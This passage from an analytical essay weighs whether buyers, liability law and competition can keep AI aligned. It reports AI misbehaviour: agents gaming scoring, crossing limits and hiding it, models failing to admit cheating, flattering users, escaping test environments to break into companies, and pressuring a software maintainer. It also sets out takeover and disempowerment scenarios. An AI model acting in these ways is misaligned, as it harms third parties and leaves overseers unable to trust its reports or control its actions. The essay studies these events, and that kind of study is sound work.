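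However, breeders select for what they can observe. For centuries, farmers in Asia have weeded rice paddies by hand, pulling up whatever didn't look like rice. They had foresight and a clear goal, but their weeding still led one kind of barnyard grass to evolve to look very much like a rice seedling, which helped it survive. Developers who discard every AI that misbehaves in tests might similarly end up with some that behave well only in tests.

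Boudry and Friederich also concede that AIs which "went feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing with one another, could be a grave danger. Their disagreement with Hendrycks is therefore mostly about whether people will keep control of how AIs reproduce. Competition could weaken that control because supervision takes time. A company that lets its AIs build and deploy their successors unchecked could move faster than one that reviews every step.

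### Obedient AI and unneeded people

Even if domestication succeeds and AI does exactly what its owners ask, people could still lose control of their future. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, described how this could happen in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In his scenario, AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as a company's profits or the number of complaints about crime. At first these figures roughly track what people want. Later, the easiest way to raise profits is to manipulate customers, and the easiest way to reduce complaints is to give people a false sense of security. By then the systems are too complicated for most people to see what has gone wrong, let alone correct it.

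In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, imagines companies that automate one job after another, including management, because automated firms are faster. These companies increasingly trade with each other. If anyone slows a company down, it loses business to the rest. Even if no machine rebels, production keeps growing and eventually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinkable water and breathable air.

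*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to culture and the state. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have practical reasons to keep people reasonably content. If AI does the work, brings in the revenue and fights the wars, those reasons weaken. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen through ordinary incentives, without a hostile AI or a single transformative breakthrough.

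Oil states are a rough precedent. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' work and taxes, and many such governments give their citizens little say. Norway is an exception, probably in part because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests institutions can survive the loss of their economic basis if they are strong enough beforehand.

The same process would undermine the argument that buyers keep AI aligned with human interests. Customers influence a market by spending money, and most people get most of their money from wages. If wages fell away, AI could keep serving its buyers perfectly but become less aligned with people at large, because fewer of them would be buyers.

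In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that such stories leave out politics. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In Jedlička's view, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, often before the harm arrives. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Expecting very powerful AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

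This is a good objection to the view that gradual disempowerment is likely. It is less reassuring about the outcome, since Jedlička expects serious conflict and a wider range of futures, some of them bad. It also gives little support to the idea that markets are enough to align AI with human interests, because the forces Jedlička describes are mostly political. Resistance also depends on leverage. Strikes work because employers need workers, so people would have to act while they were still needed.

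The fish farmers knew what would happen to the lake, but none of them could fix the problem alone. A defender of markets might argue that honest, capable and obedient AI advisers would warn people before they became irrelevant, but a warning alone would not solve this kind of problem. Such advisers would be more useful if they also helped people negotiate an agreement and check that others were keeping it.

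## Evidence on buyers, liability and rival developers

### What buyers reward

Whether markets can align AI depends largely on what buyers reward, and researchers have begun to test this. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. A third model, GPT-4o mini, simulated 20 customers, voters or readers, who compared two texts at a time, explained their reactions and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning texts. In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful, and used GPT-4o to check for deception and other problems before and after training.

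The table gives the share of texts with each problem in the version that used the comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
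| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, most of them only slightly. Llama produced about three more misleading pitches per thousand. In one example, a trained model's pitch praised the silicone in a watch case whose description never mentioned silicone. The trained Llama's pitches beat the untrained model's in about 56% of comparisons, and real people also preferred them, in 520 of 925 cases.

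Deception doesn't seem to fully explain these wins. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won only 50.5% of the time, and Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell. The simulated customers also chose only once. They never saw what they had bought, left a bad review or asked for a refund, which is how Verdon expects buyers to punish a bad seller. The results therefore apply best to markets where buyers can't check a claim and sellers don't depend on repeat customers.

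Companies' need for repeat customers doesn't protect people who like the thing that harms them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a version that treated their behaviour as justified. This group felt 25% more in the right than the others and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Some of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict, who didn't use the chatbot.

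The size of the preference is uncertain because Cheng and colleagues told the other version to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Most people would rather be agreed with than condemned, and a fair adviser would often do neither. Commercial models do lean towards agreement, however. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 of them 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other Reddit users. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

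OpenAI had already run into this problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. An update on 25 April 2025 made the model excessively flattering, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained in May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Users in its trials had liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off.

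OpenAI fixed the mistake within days without a regulator's order, which supports Verdon's view. However, the flattery was so crude that users publicly mocked it, and a subtler version would probably have lasted longer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users complained about losing the older model's warmth that the company quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

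Businesses have more reason to care about accuracy, since an AI agent's mistakes cost them money. In mid-2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed about 150 technical leaders and reported that they chose models mainly on performance rather than price. Anthropic, not a cheap supplier, had the largest share of business use, at 32%. This is some evidence that firms pay for quality, but Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and a model that writes good code may still be unsafe.

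A more direct measure of reliability is how often an agent cheats. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of 25 ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. One agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

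These figures support both sides. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so competition hasn't stopped those two companies from making relatively honest agents. But buyers could still get a model that cheated most of the time. Flash is Google's line of cheaper, faster models, and some customers may accept more cheating for a lower price. Others may not have known how much cheating to expect, since they had no such comparison before December.

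Buyers can only punish cheating they notice. The UK's AI Security Institute ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic through its hacking tests 475 times each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. All five broke the rules, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1%, and most did not admit it when asked. The institute calls these rates lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cheating.

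Verdon predicted that independent auditors would appear without a mandate, and Gray Swan's tracker shows that at least one has. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) says the tracker should help companies judge the risks of using particular models. But the White House isn't relying on demand alone. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

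### Who pays for harm to outsiders

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. InternetUA reports that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models between July and September. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

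Models from both companies also attacked "real people and organizations" in tests by the AI Security Institute, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. When it later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

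Customers could not have prevented any of this by taking their money elsewhere, because these were tests and nobody was buying the models' work. In the race model's terms, buyers repaid none of the cost of containing the AI models. The remaining check is liability, which Verdon's argument already needs wherever the victim isn't the customer.

At present, a victim would probably have to sue for negligence and show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss, when most of the evidence is on the developer's servers. The victim also has to find out who caused the loss. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* names two further cases from 2026, one involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code, and the other an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident under the EU's rules and has not said whether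 it reported the Australian one. LawAI attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the rules cover.

Verdon put liability on whoever deploys an AI. During testing that may be the developer, but in ordinary use it is usually a customer, such as a hospital or a bank. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules, points out in a model bill that developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to other businesses. Yet only developers can see the training data and test results that would show whether a model is reasonably safe. A hospital facing large damages could refuse to buy a risky model, but it has little chance of finding the fault on its own. The Institute has also drafted a strict liability bill, which would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care and would void contracts that shift the cost to someone else.

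#### Damages larger than the firm

Even strict liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent accidents that could cost more than it owns. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $2 trillion of damage, and could remove the risk by spending $5 billion. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the precaution is well worth it to society. But the lab can't lose more than its $100 billion, so the risk costs it only $1 billion on average, and it saves $4 billion by doing nothing. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof" problem in 1986, and it is worse for a start-up or for Verdon's teenager in the basement.

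Compulsory insurance can help, because an insurer with more money at stake would raise a careless lab's premium or refuse to cover it. But insurers' resources are also limited. Natural catastrophes worldwide cost them about $140 billion in 2024, or 7% of the $2 trillion in the example.

Insurers are already cautious about AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several American insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. But Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and some Lloyd's underwriters began covering losses from faulty chatbots in 2025. Insurers seem willing to cover one company's bad chatbot because they can estimate the loss.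 They are more worried about a single fault in a widely used model that harms thousands of customers at once.

American law deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by combining insurance with a shared fund. Operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site and contribute to an industry pool after a serious accident, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. The law caps their liability, so the public bears the risk of losses above the cap. Inspections and licensing provide much of the pressure to operate safely that the threat of damages can't.

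Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed letting courts add punitive damages when an AI does a small amount of harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The damages would reflect the larger risk, so a lab whose agent broke into another company might owe far more than the cost of repairs. Courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that hadn't happened, which is difficult, but labs would have a reason to worry about near misses while they could still pay the damages.

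Congress has several narrower proposals. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders harmed by an AI to sue its developer (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

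The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for actions that their models take against third parties without anyone intending it, a description that fits the Hugging Face break-in. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use, and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. These powers matter most for disasters that damages can't cover. But the draft has only one Republican backer, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of it would take 18 months to take effect.

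### Whether rivals cut safety

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its handling of dangerous capabilities. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause permits OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, but isn't evidence that it has done so. Still, a careless competitor could lead a more careful company to lower its standards, much as Leahy would predict.

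Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, promised to pause the training of more powerful models if safety measures fell behind. A revision in October 2024 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the world could become less safe. The new policy was less binding, but it promised regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

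This is probably the best evidence for Leahy's side, because Anthropic had built its reputation on safety and still thought the drawbacks of keeping the promise alone were too great. Its reasoning may be correct, but a company that didn't want to stop would likely give the same reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell which is the case.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has long described a more hopeful process, a "race to the top", in which labs come under pressure to copy a good practice once a competitor benefits from it. OpenAI published the first version of its framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Competition doesn't fully explain this, because governments were also pressing for such policies, and at a summit in Seoul that month 16 companies promised to write them. Labs can also copy loopholes, as the clauses about careless competitors suggest.

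Moonshot, a Chinese developer, offers a clearer case of a company giving something up. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Most of the benefit goes to people whom hackers might otherwise have attacked, and they pay Moonshot nothing. But the sacrifice was limited. The model still scored far above its predecessor's 33%, and Moonshot later published the weights, so other people can try to train the missing skills back in. Moonshot was also among the developers whose models cheated most in Gray Swan's test, so it doesn't fit the expectation that labs protect their buyers first and outsiders last.

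#### "Pacing the Frontier"

The petition in which lab employees complained of competitive pressure was an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It appeared on 28 July 2026, signed by 1,134 employees of AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The number of signatories rose to 1,324 within days, according to Willison (2026).

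The tools in the letter were for slowing development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to Axios, OpenAI backed the idea as a company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The Decoder collected some signatories' doubts from the letter's website. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. In September, campaign groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation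 (2026) told the Senate that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

Critics suspect that such appeals mainly help companies that are already ahead. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Amodei's other requests add to the suspicion. Willison notes that Anthropic didn't sign a separate letter supporting open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei denied ever calling for a ban on them, but he wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's lead even if it didn't improve safety.

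The letter is weak evidence for the charge, since it proposed no licence, fee or threshold that would shut out a smaller company, and 1,324 employees don't all share their employers' interests. The legislation that labs ask for is a better test. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than an existing proposal and might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. If Hashim is right, Anthropic was looking after its own interests by asking for too little regulation, whereas Sacks had alleged that it was asking for too much.
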